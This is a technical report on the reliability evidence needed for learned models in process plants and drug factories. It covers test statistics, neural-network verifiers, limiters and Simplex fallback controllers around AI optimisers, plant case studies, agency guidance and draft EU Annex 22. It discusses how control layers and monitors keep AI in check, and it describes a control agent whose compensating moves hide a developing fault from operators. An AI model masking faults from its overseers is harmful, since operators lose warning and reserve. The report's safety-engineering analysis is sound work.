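Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. If observers start with no opinion about a program and watch it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

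$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. Observers could expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they practically believed in that figure before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini find little else to justify such a belief. Engineers can build a beam stronger than necessary, and the margin protects against a whole range of loads. Software has no comparable margin because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. A development method's good record helps only modestly. If nobody had a prior view of the method, five successes in five projects would give the sixth a 6/7, or 86 percent, probability of success.

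If tests show that two learned models each fail less than one time in ten, it does not follow that the pair, voting together, fails less than one time in a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini reject this inference for conventional software because separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two models trained on the same plant's records would probably have the same weakness.

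### Why process plants are an easier case

Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest for software that runs continuously, such as flight controls. They note an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. In their example, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 16 days at one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to run each test, and that checking the answers adds time.

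A reactor's shutdown function fits this exception. If each simulated emergency took a minute, the 29,956 tests for SIL 4 would take about 21 days, so computing time is a minor obstacle. It is harder to find 29,956 emergencies that represent what the plant will really do.

At SIL 1 and the easier end of SIL 2, a few hundred well-chosen test cases could be enough, and engineers could examine the physics of each one. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that statistical methods have been used successfully to assess protection software for British nuclear plants. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) concludes that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in all cases. Ladkin and Littlewood are more cautious, finding that testing alone is rarely sufficient and that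 there are significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards. Littlewood and Strigini would design the surrounding system so that it does not need extremely reliable software, and they cite a British nuclear guideline that never assumed a software PFD below 0.0001.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the assessor's belief before testing. In the simplest version, the prior is equivalent to a number of failure-free tests already completed. If it is worth 200 tests, the number required for SIL 2 falls from 299 to 99, but the assessor has to justify the 200.

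Salako and Muhammad use a more cautious version of the calculation. The assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few ranges, and they use the worst distribution that fits those statements. In their earlier example, one set of ranges raises the requirement from 4,602 demands without failure to 46,861, or to 52,320 if one demand fails. With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes follow.

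For conventional software, disciplined development can provide some prior confidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose experiments to check a theory that starts from confidence that a program has no faults. That confidence is plausible for 32 cases of trip logic, but it is a poor starting point for a learned model, which normally has a known error rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that published conservative methods assumed tests without failures, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. A plant could still have useful prior evidence, such as results from the same frozen model on a sister reactor, if the two reactors face the same emergencies.

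### Proofs about small networks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, including untested ones. It calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for the values in each layer of the network, ending with the output. If the output limits lie on the safe side, the verifier has proved the property. If they are too wide to decide, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. It may instead find a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

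*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best of these tools settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Some of the networks are about the size a reactor might need. Each network in one set, built for aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Another set covers control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must prove safety over the entire range of states. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also describes monotonicity, a property that would suit a plant. It means that the output moves in only one direction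 as an input rises. For the reactor, engineers might require that a higher pressure never makes a trip less likely.

The verifiers are themselves software and make mistakes. In 2026 the winner gave one incorrect answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94 that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to a limit may count as valid or invalid depending on how the computer runs the network. A plant would therefore have to run the verified network on unchanged hardware and software.

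A proof also covers only the property that engineers have written down. If they can state the complete trip rule, the 32-case program will apply it without a network. If they can state only part of it, such as tripping above 50 psi, a conventional trip running alongside the network gives the same protection as the proof. It is hard to state even a partial property for an assistant's free-text advice.

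Proofs are more useful for making each test cover more cases. If a verifier proves that the tablet grader gives the same grade to every photograph within a small distance of a tested one, a single test covers all of them. The distances are still short. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5 percent of small test images correctly. The verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value for only 66 percent of all the images. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

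## Keeping AI outside the safety system: optimisers, control-room agents and operator advice

Gathering enough evidence for a learned model inside a safety instrumented function (SIF) is hard, so plants that want AI usually put it outside the safety instrumented system (SIS). The AI helps to run the process, or advises the people who run it, and the SIS shuts the plant down at the same limits as before. Supporters argue that the worst an AI mistake can then cause is a shutdown. That is true only while the other protections stay as strong, and the plant needs the SIS no more often, than the hazard study assumed.

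### From the AI's output to the valve

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in running a plant. The AI can suggest set points to operators, enter set points for conventional controllers to follow, or calculate the valve positions itself. In the second role, on the example reactor, a request to feed faster might pass through these steps:

1. The optimiser reads the plant's temperatures, pressures and flows, and asks for a feed of 130 kilograms an hour.
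2. A few lines of conventional logic compare the request with limits that engineers chose beforehand. They cut it to 110 and let the feed rise by no more than 2 kilograms an hour each minute. If the optimiser stops responding, they hold the last valid set point.
3. An ordinary flow controller moves the feed valve until the measured flow matches the set point.
4. The control system's alarms and interlocks stay active. An interlock blocks or forces an action under a fixed condition, for example by refusing to open the feed valve while the stirrer is off.
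5. If the pressure reaches 50 psi, the SIS closes a second feed valve. It uses its own transmitters and takes no account of what the optimiser asked for.

The last step protects the plant only if the optimiser cannot change the trip limit, bypass the function or alter the readings it uses. The SIS also needs its own valve, because a shared valve that stuck open could both start the runaway and defeat the trip.

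*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting AI at the core of industrial control, but it too leaves motors and valves to deterministic logic, which an AI agent writes. The paper tests this design on a sorting line, with three coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. If the same AI also wrote the limits in step 2, one misunderstanding could produce both a bad request and a limit that allows it.

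### A simple controller in reserve

A limiter trims the AI's requests one at a time. In another arrangement, often called the Simplex architecture, a simple, fully verified controller takes over from the complex one. A small piece of decision logic chooses between them by checking whether the simple controller could still bring the plant to safety from its current state, so it doesn't have to judge whether the AI's request is sensible.

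For the reactor, the simple controller might stop the feed and open the cooling fully. The worst case is that the cooling then fails and all the unreacted material in the vessel reacts at once. The temperature would rise to about

$$T_{\text{max}} = T + X\,\Delta T$$

where $T$ is the present temperature, $X$ is the unreacted share of the full charge, and $\Delta T$ is the rise that the full charge would cause with no cooling. Suppose the reactor runs at 80°C, the full charge would add 150°C, and the contents start to decompose at 140°C. The unreacted share must then stay below 40 percent, because 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140. The decision logic might switch controllers at 35 percent, to allow for the material that enters while the valve closes. If the optimiser raised the temperature to 100°C, the highest safe share would fall to 27 percent, and the switching point would have to fall with it.

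Unlike a fixed cap on the feed rate, this rule accounts for accumulated material and lets the optimiser operate wherever recovery is possible. But the logic has to estimate the unreacted share from the feed and the heat removed, and it depends on the 140°C figure being accurate. The owners of the Louisville factory had no such figure for their syrup.

The arrangement also needs a simple controller that can run the process, or at least bring it to a safe state. Such a controller may not be available, because some companies choose AI for processes where conventional control has failed.

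### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa (2023) describes the control of a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan as the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The column, which ENEOS Materials took over from JSR in April 2022, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Attempts to automate this had failed, both with ordinary controllers and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to give those controllers their set points.

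Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model tries an action, receives a score from a formula called the reward function, and gradually favours actions that score well. To avoid experiments on a working column, the engineers trained theirs on a simulator of the plant. They then checked its choices against live readings and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes a further six months in which operators reviewed each of the model's recommendations and, if they accepted it, typed it into the control system.

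The model moved the valves itself only after that. Conventional rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could stop it at any time. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from uneasy operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

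ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that over the following year the model kept the column stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. They also report that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level, which accounts for only part of the plant's steam use. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the model had run for more than four years without causing problems.

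All these figures come from the two companies, whose accounts omit the number of safety trips or alarms before and after the change, how often the rules had to restrain the model, and how often operators have switched it off. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement cites the same model's continued use after plant modifications in the 2022 maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness, but the later interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. It is therefore unclear whether the years of operation are evidence about a single model.

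Even four trouble-free years is a short record for a hazard study. If problems occur at a constant rate, four years without one shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that they occur less than about 0.75 times a year. To show that a model causes a dangerous upset less than once in ten years, the plant would need 30 years without one. The safety argument therefore has to rely on the limits, interlocks and SIS. Sakura similarly described the model as "never the only safety barrier".

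### From one column to a standard product

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were controlling gas treatment at the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili plant. The agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not large language models (LLMs). They run the unit that uses liquid amine to remove acid gases, typically hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, brought them into service in three phases, and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results were reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

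Yokogawa has since made the technology a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system. Version R7.02 went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article from Le Fil IA, a French news service written by AI agents, reports that the AI control block runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary control loops and that operators follow it on their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could eventually gain the function through an ordinary upgrade.

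Running the AI block in the controller is convenient for operators but affects the layer of protection analysis (LOPA). If the block causes an upset, and the alarm that should warn the operator comes from the same controller, that alarm is hard to count as an independent layer of protection.

### Agents in the control room at Ruwais

The Yokkaichi model controls two valves, while Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, is aiming at the work of the control-room operator. Its showcase is Borouge's plastics complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) summarises a June 2026 industry panel that put the Middle East furthest ahead in adopting industrial AI and found North American companies more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them.

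The project began in June 2025. Honeywell IAC's *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) describes its aim, an AI-driven control room for full-scale operation, but reports no results. After trials in 2025, Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in live production. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the trial indicated potential for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs, but Borouge had not measured these gains.

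Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition in June and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Its agents detect abnormal situations and can act on the operator's behalf. In several pilots, the software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Emerson also launched intelligent agents in July, for operators of power and water plants (Automation World, *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, 2026).

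Five minutes can matter a great deal. At Louisville, the rupture came 18 minutes after the vent valve was closed. But an average lead time is hard to interpret without the number of incidents the software missed, because the average leaves them out. The number of false warnings matters just as much. Suppose a control room has one real incident a day, and the software checks the plant every minute and wrongly predicts an incident in 1 percent of its checks. Operators would get about 14 false warnings a day, so even if the software caught every real incident, only one warning in 15 would be genuine.

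Honeywell's announcement gives neither figure, and does not specify which valves and set points the agents may change, what limits apply to them, or how they relate to the SIS. The arrangement at Ruwais may well resemble the one at Yokkaichi, but outsiders cannot check this.

An agent that acts early can also hide a fault. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the agent can keep the temperature normal by opening the cooling valve a little further each day. No alarm sounds until the valve is fully open, and by then the operator has no cooling in reserve. Conventional controllers do this too, but an agent that can adjust several valves at once can hide the fault for longer. Plants can counter this by putting an alarm on the valve's position as well as on the temperature.

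### The example reactor, closer to its limits

In the LOPA for the example reactor, the engineers assumed one loss of cooling in ten years. The SIF they then designed has an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.0088. Suppose the owner now adds an optimiser that feeds the reactor faster. The SIF is unchanged, but the reactor gives off more heat, so a brief dip in cooling that used to be harmless can now start a runaway. Suppose this raises the frequency of runaways from 0.1 to 0.3 a year.

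| Case | Runaways per year | Alarm and operator fail | Burst vessels per year, without the SIF | Burst vessels per year, with the SIF | Compared with the tolerable frequency | PFD the SIF would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0000009 | 0.4 times | 0.02 (SIL 1) |
| Closer to the limits | 0.3 | 1 in 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0000026 | 1.3 times | 0.0067 (SIL 2) |
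| Original rate, no credit for the operator | 0.1 | Always | 0.001 | 0.0000088 | 4.4 times | 0.002 (SIL 2) |
| Closer to the limits, no credit for the operator | 0.3 | Always | 0.003 | 0.000026 | 13 times | 0.00067 (SIL 3) |

The tripled rate alone takes the reactor past the frequency its owner will tolerate. Testing the SIF twice a year would lower its PFDavg to 0.0044, which is low enough by calculation, but a SIL 2 function must also meet stricter redundancy rules.

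The last row shows a more serious case, in which the SIF would have to meet SIL 3 because the operator's credit is lost. This could happen if the alarm comes from the controller that runs the AI, or if a faster reaction leaves the operator too little time to respond. With three transmitters, two valves and annual tests, the SIF's PFDavg would be about 0.0013, twice the owner's target. Testing every six months would reduce it to 0.00065, just within the target.

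Even a SIL 3 function may not be enough, because the optimiser can also make the SIF less effective. Faster feeding may leave so much unreacted material in the vessel that closing the feed valve does not stop the reaction. Designers also sized the relief valve for a particular amount of gas and vapour. If it were too small for the new conditions and lost its credit as well, the SIF would need a PFD of about 0.000007, which is beyond SIL 4.

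The owner would probably not notice the change from the accident record, because at 0.3 runaways a year there is still a 22 percent chance of five years without one. Staff can learn more by tracking frequent events, such as how many times the limits cut the optimiser's requests, how close the pressure comes to 50 psi, and how many alarms sound each week. They can also prevent the problem by setting the optimiser's limits at the feed rates, temperatures and fill levels that the hazard study assumed. Before going beyond those values, the owner has to repeat the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and LOPA.

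### Whether better control means fewer emergencies

Supporters of AI control can reasonably use the same calculation to argue for it. Many demands on a safety system begin with ordinary upsets, so a controller that handles upsets better should cause fewer demands. If the optimiser halved the reactor's runaways to 0.05 a year and everything else stayed the same, the vessel would burst half as often.

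Whether this happens depends on how the owner uses the improvement. In a note to its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa explains that advanced process control reduces deviations and so makes it possible to run closer to the limits of operating performance. Suppose the reactor's pressure averages 40 psi and typically varies by 2 psi either way. If a better controller reduces the variation to 1 psi, the owner can leave the average at 40 and have fewer trips, or raise it to 45 and get more product. At 45, ordinary variations would reach the trip limit about as rarely as before. But if the cooling failed and the pressure rose by 1 psi a minute, the operator would have 5 minutes before it reached 50 psi, instead of 10.

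The evidence for fewer emergencies is indirect. At Yokkaichi, the column's level stayed within about 5 percent of its target, no product fell outside specification during the 35 days, and the savings came from using waste heat instead of steam. None of this required running closer to a dangerous limit, so the column may well be safer. The results at Fadhili are harder to interpret. Using less amine saves energy, but it may also leave less in reserve if the incoming gas suddenly contains more hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic. Neither site's published results compare demands on the safety system before and after the AI was introduced. Plants record their trips, so the comparison should be easy to make, and it would be better evidence of whether AI reduces emergencies than another figure for energy savings.

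### What the cyber agencies advised

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives owners of critical infrastructure voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

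The agencies warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control because they can invent plausible falsehoods. They expect predictive models to run near the equipment, for example in local controllers, and LLMs to run mostly in the business network on data that the plant has exported. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant, so that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot use it to reach the controllers.

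They do not forbid AI from controlling equipment. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. Owners should also:

- check first whether an established technology would do the job;
- test the AI away from the live plant;
- set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
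- add the AI's new ways of failing, and the means of bypassing it, to the plant's functional-safety procedures;
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can separate them from an operator's.

The Yokkaichi project followed much of this advice before it existed. It chose a task that conventional control had not solved, tested in simulation, kept operators in the loop for six months and left them a way to stop the model. It departs from the advice in normal operation, when the model moves the valves and people only monitor. This is easier to defend than it would be for a fast reaction, because the model has rule-based limits and the column changes slowly enough that operators used to adjust it every quarter of an hour. Every action that Honeywell's agents can take without approval would need a similar justification.

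The agencies suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection as operators' processes mature, but this fits badly with functional-safety practice. A fixed limit, such as 50 psi, is easy to specify and test. An anomaly detector has to learn what is normal, and if the optimiser moves the plant gradually, the detector may learn the new conditions as normal too. An anomaly detector could be a useful addition to the fixed limit but is a poor replacement for it.

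### Operators who watch instead of operating

The separated architecture relies on people to notice when the AI is wrong and to run the plant when it is off. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may overlook problems the AI misses, and may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies offer no measurements of either effect.

Research on both effects predates the present tools, and much of it comes from aviation. In a simulated flight task in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had a reliable but imperfect automated aid with people who had none. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. Both errors are forms of automation bias. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator.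 The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning held up well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument.

Neither study involved plant operators, who usually have more time than pilots and work in teams. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants in 1983. Automation takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves operators the hard ones, which arise without warning and which they now practise less.

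Yokkaichi shows how this loss of skill could develop. Adjusting the valves every 15 minutes gave operators about 35,000 adjustments a year, shared among the shifts. A plant employee was confident in the interview that "if things go wrong, we can simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation. On this column, normal operation meant people adjusting two valves by judgement, because conventional control could not do it. In 2022 every operator had recent practice, but one who joined in 2024 may have had almost none. Knowing when to turn a valve and how far is harder than turning it, and is closer to the skill the pilots lost.

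In the same interview, staff say they learn by watching the model make moves that no person would have thought of. This could improve their understanding of the column, but they add that a person cannot operate both valves at once, so they may not be able to repeat those moves. Regular practice would be more reliable. If the plant switched the model off for one shift a month, the column would use about two-thirds more steam to hold its level during that shift, a small sacrifice to keep the fallback usable. The agencies also recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own senses.

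Honeywell presents its product partly as a way to cope with the retirement of experienced operators. It expects the agents to help less experienced staff run plants as veterans would, and to widen each operator's responsibilities, which affects staffing. This would help on ordinary days, but in an emergency that the agents do not recognise, a less experienced operator would have to manage a larger part of the plant without their help.

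A LOPA can easily overstate the protection that an operator and an AI provide together. The AI's warning prevents nothing until the operator acts on it, so both protections fail if the operator is busy elsewhere or has learned to ignore false warnings. Even if the operator misses one alarm in ten and the AI misses one incident in ten, the analyst cannot multiply the two and conclude that both fail only once in a hundred. The analyst should count one layer, with a failure probability of one in ten at best, and only if operators still practise responding without the AI.

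## Drug manufacturing: validated processes and the proposed exclusion of generative AI

In a refinery, an independent shutdown system can stop an AI optimiser's mistake from hurting anyone. Drug factories have no equivalent safeguard for the product itself. A tablet with half its proper dose looks like any other, so neither the pharmacist nor the patient is likely to notice. Regulators therefore expect manufacturers to validate the production process. In July 2025 European regulators proposed rules for validating AI. Their draft would bar large language models (LLMs) from any use that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

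### Why testing samples is not enough

A laboratory commonly checks that a large batch of injections is sterile by taking 20 containers and watching whether anything grows from their contents. The test destroys the containers, so the laboratory can't test the whole batch. If 1 percent of the containers are contaminated, the chance that all 20 samples are clean is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If one in 1,000 is contaminated, the chance is 98 percent. The laboratory would have to destroy about 3,000 containers for a 95 percent chance of finding contamination that rare.

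Faults also tend to cluster. In 1972 five patients at a hospital in Devonport, England, died after receiving contaminated glucose infusions. Air trapped in the steriliser had kept the bottles at the bottom from reaching the required temperature. Those higher up were sterile, so any number of samples from the upper shelves would have passed. A thermometer in the coldest part of the steriliser gives better evidence about the whole batch than testing a few bottles.

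### Validating the process and its computers

Suppose a factory makes tablets by mixing a little of the drug into a lot of filler. If it mixes too briefly, some tablets get too much of the drug and others too little, and if it mixes for too long, some powders separate again. In 2011 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divided process validation into three stages. In process design, developers find settings that work, say 12 to 18 minutes of mixing. In process qualification, the factory makes full-scale batches with its own staff and equipment and takes many more samples than usual, including from corners of the mixer where the drug might collect. In continued process verification, the factory monitors the process for as long as it makes the product.

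Under European guidance, three consecutive successful batches are generally acceptable as the minimum for traditional process validation. Three successes are weak statistical evidence, but they are useful because engineers understand mixing and can expect 14 minutes to give much the same result as 13 or 15. Nobody understands in the same way how a learned model behaves between the inputs it was tested on, so AI validation has to rely more on statistical evidence from tests.

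Computers need validation as well. If software runs the mixer, the factory writes down what the software must do, checks that the correct version is on the correct equipment, tests each function at its limits, and then runs the system in normal production. The system also needs an audit trail, a protected record of who changed which data and when. In the EU, Annex 11 of the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines covers computerised systems, and its current version dates from 2011. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a revised draft extends risk management to every step of a system's life and tightens the rules on suppliers, audit trails and security.

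Change control keeps this evidence valid. Before the factory buys a larger mixer or installs a new software version, its quality staff decide which tests to repeat. GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026* reports that the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates in Europe and beyond, has replaced its 2007 recommendations on validation with a single, longer document. The new document is guidance for inspectors and has no legal force.

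### How FDA matches evidence to risk

The FDA finalised its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. It applies to software that medical device makers use in production and quality work, so it does not govern drug factories, but it shows how the agency matches testing to risk. A manufacturer first defines what the software is for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably endanger a patient. Software that controls a sterilisation temperature needs planned, documented tests, but an experienced tester may check a tool that schedules staff training by trying to break it and recording the result. Drug makers must still follow older regulations that require them to check automated equipment under a written programme.

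In January 2025, FDA published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including evidence from manufacturing. The company works through seven steps to show that the model is credible for one defined use, which *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) distinguishes from conventional validation. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. If a camera system checks the fill level of every vial, the decision relies less on the model when the laboratory also measures a sample of vials from each batch.

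Neither document excludes a technology by name. IFPMA (2026), the international association of research-based drug companies, notes that FDA also treats AI as a priority in its advanced manufacturing programme. The European drafters took a different approach.

### What draft Annex 22 covers

The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, and the full text appears as PIC/S's *Annex 22*. It would supplement Annex 11 and would also apply to factories outside the EU that export medicines there. It covers models that learned from data and are used in what it calls critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

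The draft's scope is limited to models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft explicitly applies the same exclusion to generative AI and LLMs. In non-critical work, qualified staff may use these models if they take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

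The second condition is easy to misread because the draft calls the excluded models "probabilistic". A network that outputs a 93 percent probability that a tablet is chipped meets the condition if it gives 93 percent every time it receives the same photograph.

### A tablet inspector under the draft

Suppose the factory wants to replace its tablet inspectors with a neural network. It uses the frozen tablet grader described earlier, on hardware that does not change, so the model is within the scope. The figures below are illustrative.

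A process expert first describes the intended use, including the lighting, the tablet presses, and the common and rare defects. Here the defects are chips, cracks, and tablets of another product left in the machine. Leftover tablets are the most dangerous because a patient would take the wrong drug. The expert then sets acceptance criteria, which the factory approves before testing begins.

Those criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the factory has to know how well its inspectors do. It mixes 1,000 defective tablets into normal production without telling the inspectors which they are, and counts how many of them the inspectors accept. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured this. If so, the clause requires them to study their own staff before they can approve a model.

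The draft is strict about keeping the test separate from the training:

- The developers must never have had access to the test photographs, and an audit trail must record who opened them.
- A tablet used in training cannot normally appear in the final test, even in a new photograph.
- The factory must record how often it has used each set of test data. This discourages developers from retraining and retesting until the model passes by luck.
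- Experts or laboratory tests must confirm the correct label for each tablet.
- Photographs made by generative AI are "not recommended" as test data, so the factory has to chip and crack real tablets.

The model also needs a confidence threshold below which it does not decide. For example, the factory might accept a tablet if the model estimates the probability of a defect at below 5 percent, reject it if the estimate is above 90 percent, and mark anything in between "undecided" for a person to inspect. The factory should set these limits before the final test, because adjusting them to the test results would make the test part of the development.

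The confusion matrix below compares the network's classifications of the tablets with their true classes. The last column shows how many of these tablets the inspectors accepted.

| True condition | Tablets | Network accepts | Undecided | Network rejects | Inspectors accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10,000 | 9,700 | 180 | 120 | Not measured |
| Chipped | 600 | 6 | 24 | 570 | 18 |
| Cracked | 300 | 6 | 12 | 282 | 12 |
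| From another product | 100 | 6 | 6 | 88 | 1 |
| All defective | 1,000 | 18 | 42 | 940 | 31 |

Overall the network looks better than the inspectors, since it accepts 18 defective tablets and they accept 31. A few of the 42 undecided ones would also get past the person who checks them, but probably not enough to close the gap. On tablets from another product, however, the network does six times worse, plausibly because it learned to look for damage and these tablets are undamaged. The draft allows separate acceptance criteria for each subgroup, and an expert who had set a criterion for foreign tablets would fail this network. The factory would then have to investigate and either retrain the network or put a simple check of colour and shape in front of it.

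The subgroup is also too small. If the network caught all 100 foreign tablets, that would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that it misses fewer than 3 percent of such tablets. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent would take 299 tablets without a miss, the same number as for a SIL 2 function. The draft requires enough data for "adequate statistical confidence" in each subgroup but leaves the figure to the manufacturer.

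During testing, the system also has to record which features led to each decision, for example with a heat map that highlights the parts of the photograph that mattered most. If the factory had photographed all its chipped tablets on the same scratched tray, the heat map might show that the network was using the scratch to identify them.

The results would be different in production, where defects are much rarer than in the test. If one tablet in 1,000 is defective, a batch of a million contains 1,000 defective tablets. The network would reject about 12,000 good tablets and send about 18,000 to people as undecided, of which only 42 would be defective. At five seconds each, the review would take 25 hours, and reviewers would see more than 400 good tablets for every defective one, which makes it easy to start accepting everything. Accuracy, one of the metrics that the draft suggests, would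 not reveal the problem, because a network that accepted every tablet would be 99.9 percent accurate on this batch.

### Keeping the model under control

Once the network is in use, the factory must evaluate any change to the model, the system or the process and decide whether to test again. This includes changes to the physical objects that the model examines, such as greyer powder from a new supplier. The factory must also monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still resemble those it was tested on.

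In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedures) and propose a risk class for each. Quality staff approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to reports without words such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been high risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before a new site can use the tool.

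The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records, possibly of a review of every output. Bhandari considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. At Bhandari's client, reviewing every output did not catch the error, which was visible only when several months of results were compared. A manufacturer that relies on human review therefore also needs someone to check for trends over time.

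### The dispute over probabilistic output

The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but repeatable output makes errors easier to investigate and tests more meaningful. Drapeau calls the validated state "a claim about continuity" between the system the factory tested and the one it is running.

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments, and its notes of a February meeting record that industry associations wanted the option of using generative AI and LLMs in critical applications, under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet. EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, gave an update on the comments at a conference in April. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the main themes was that the guidance should not categorically prohibit a technology. The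 engineering society ISPE, in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, suggested stating in the draft's principles that quality risk management applies to AI.

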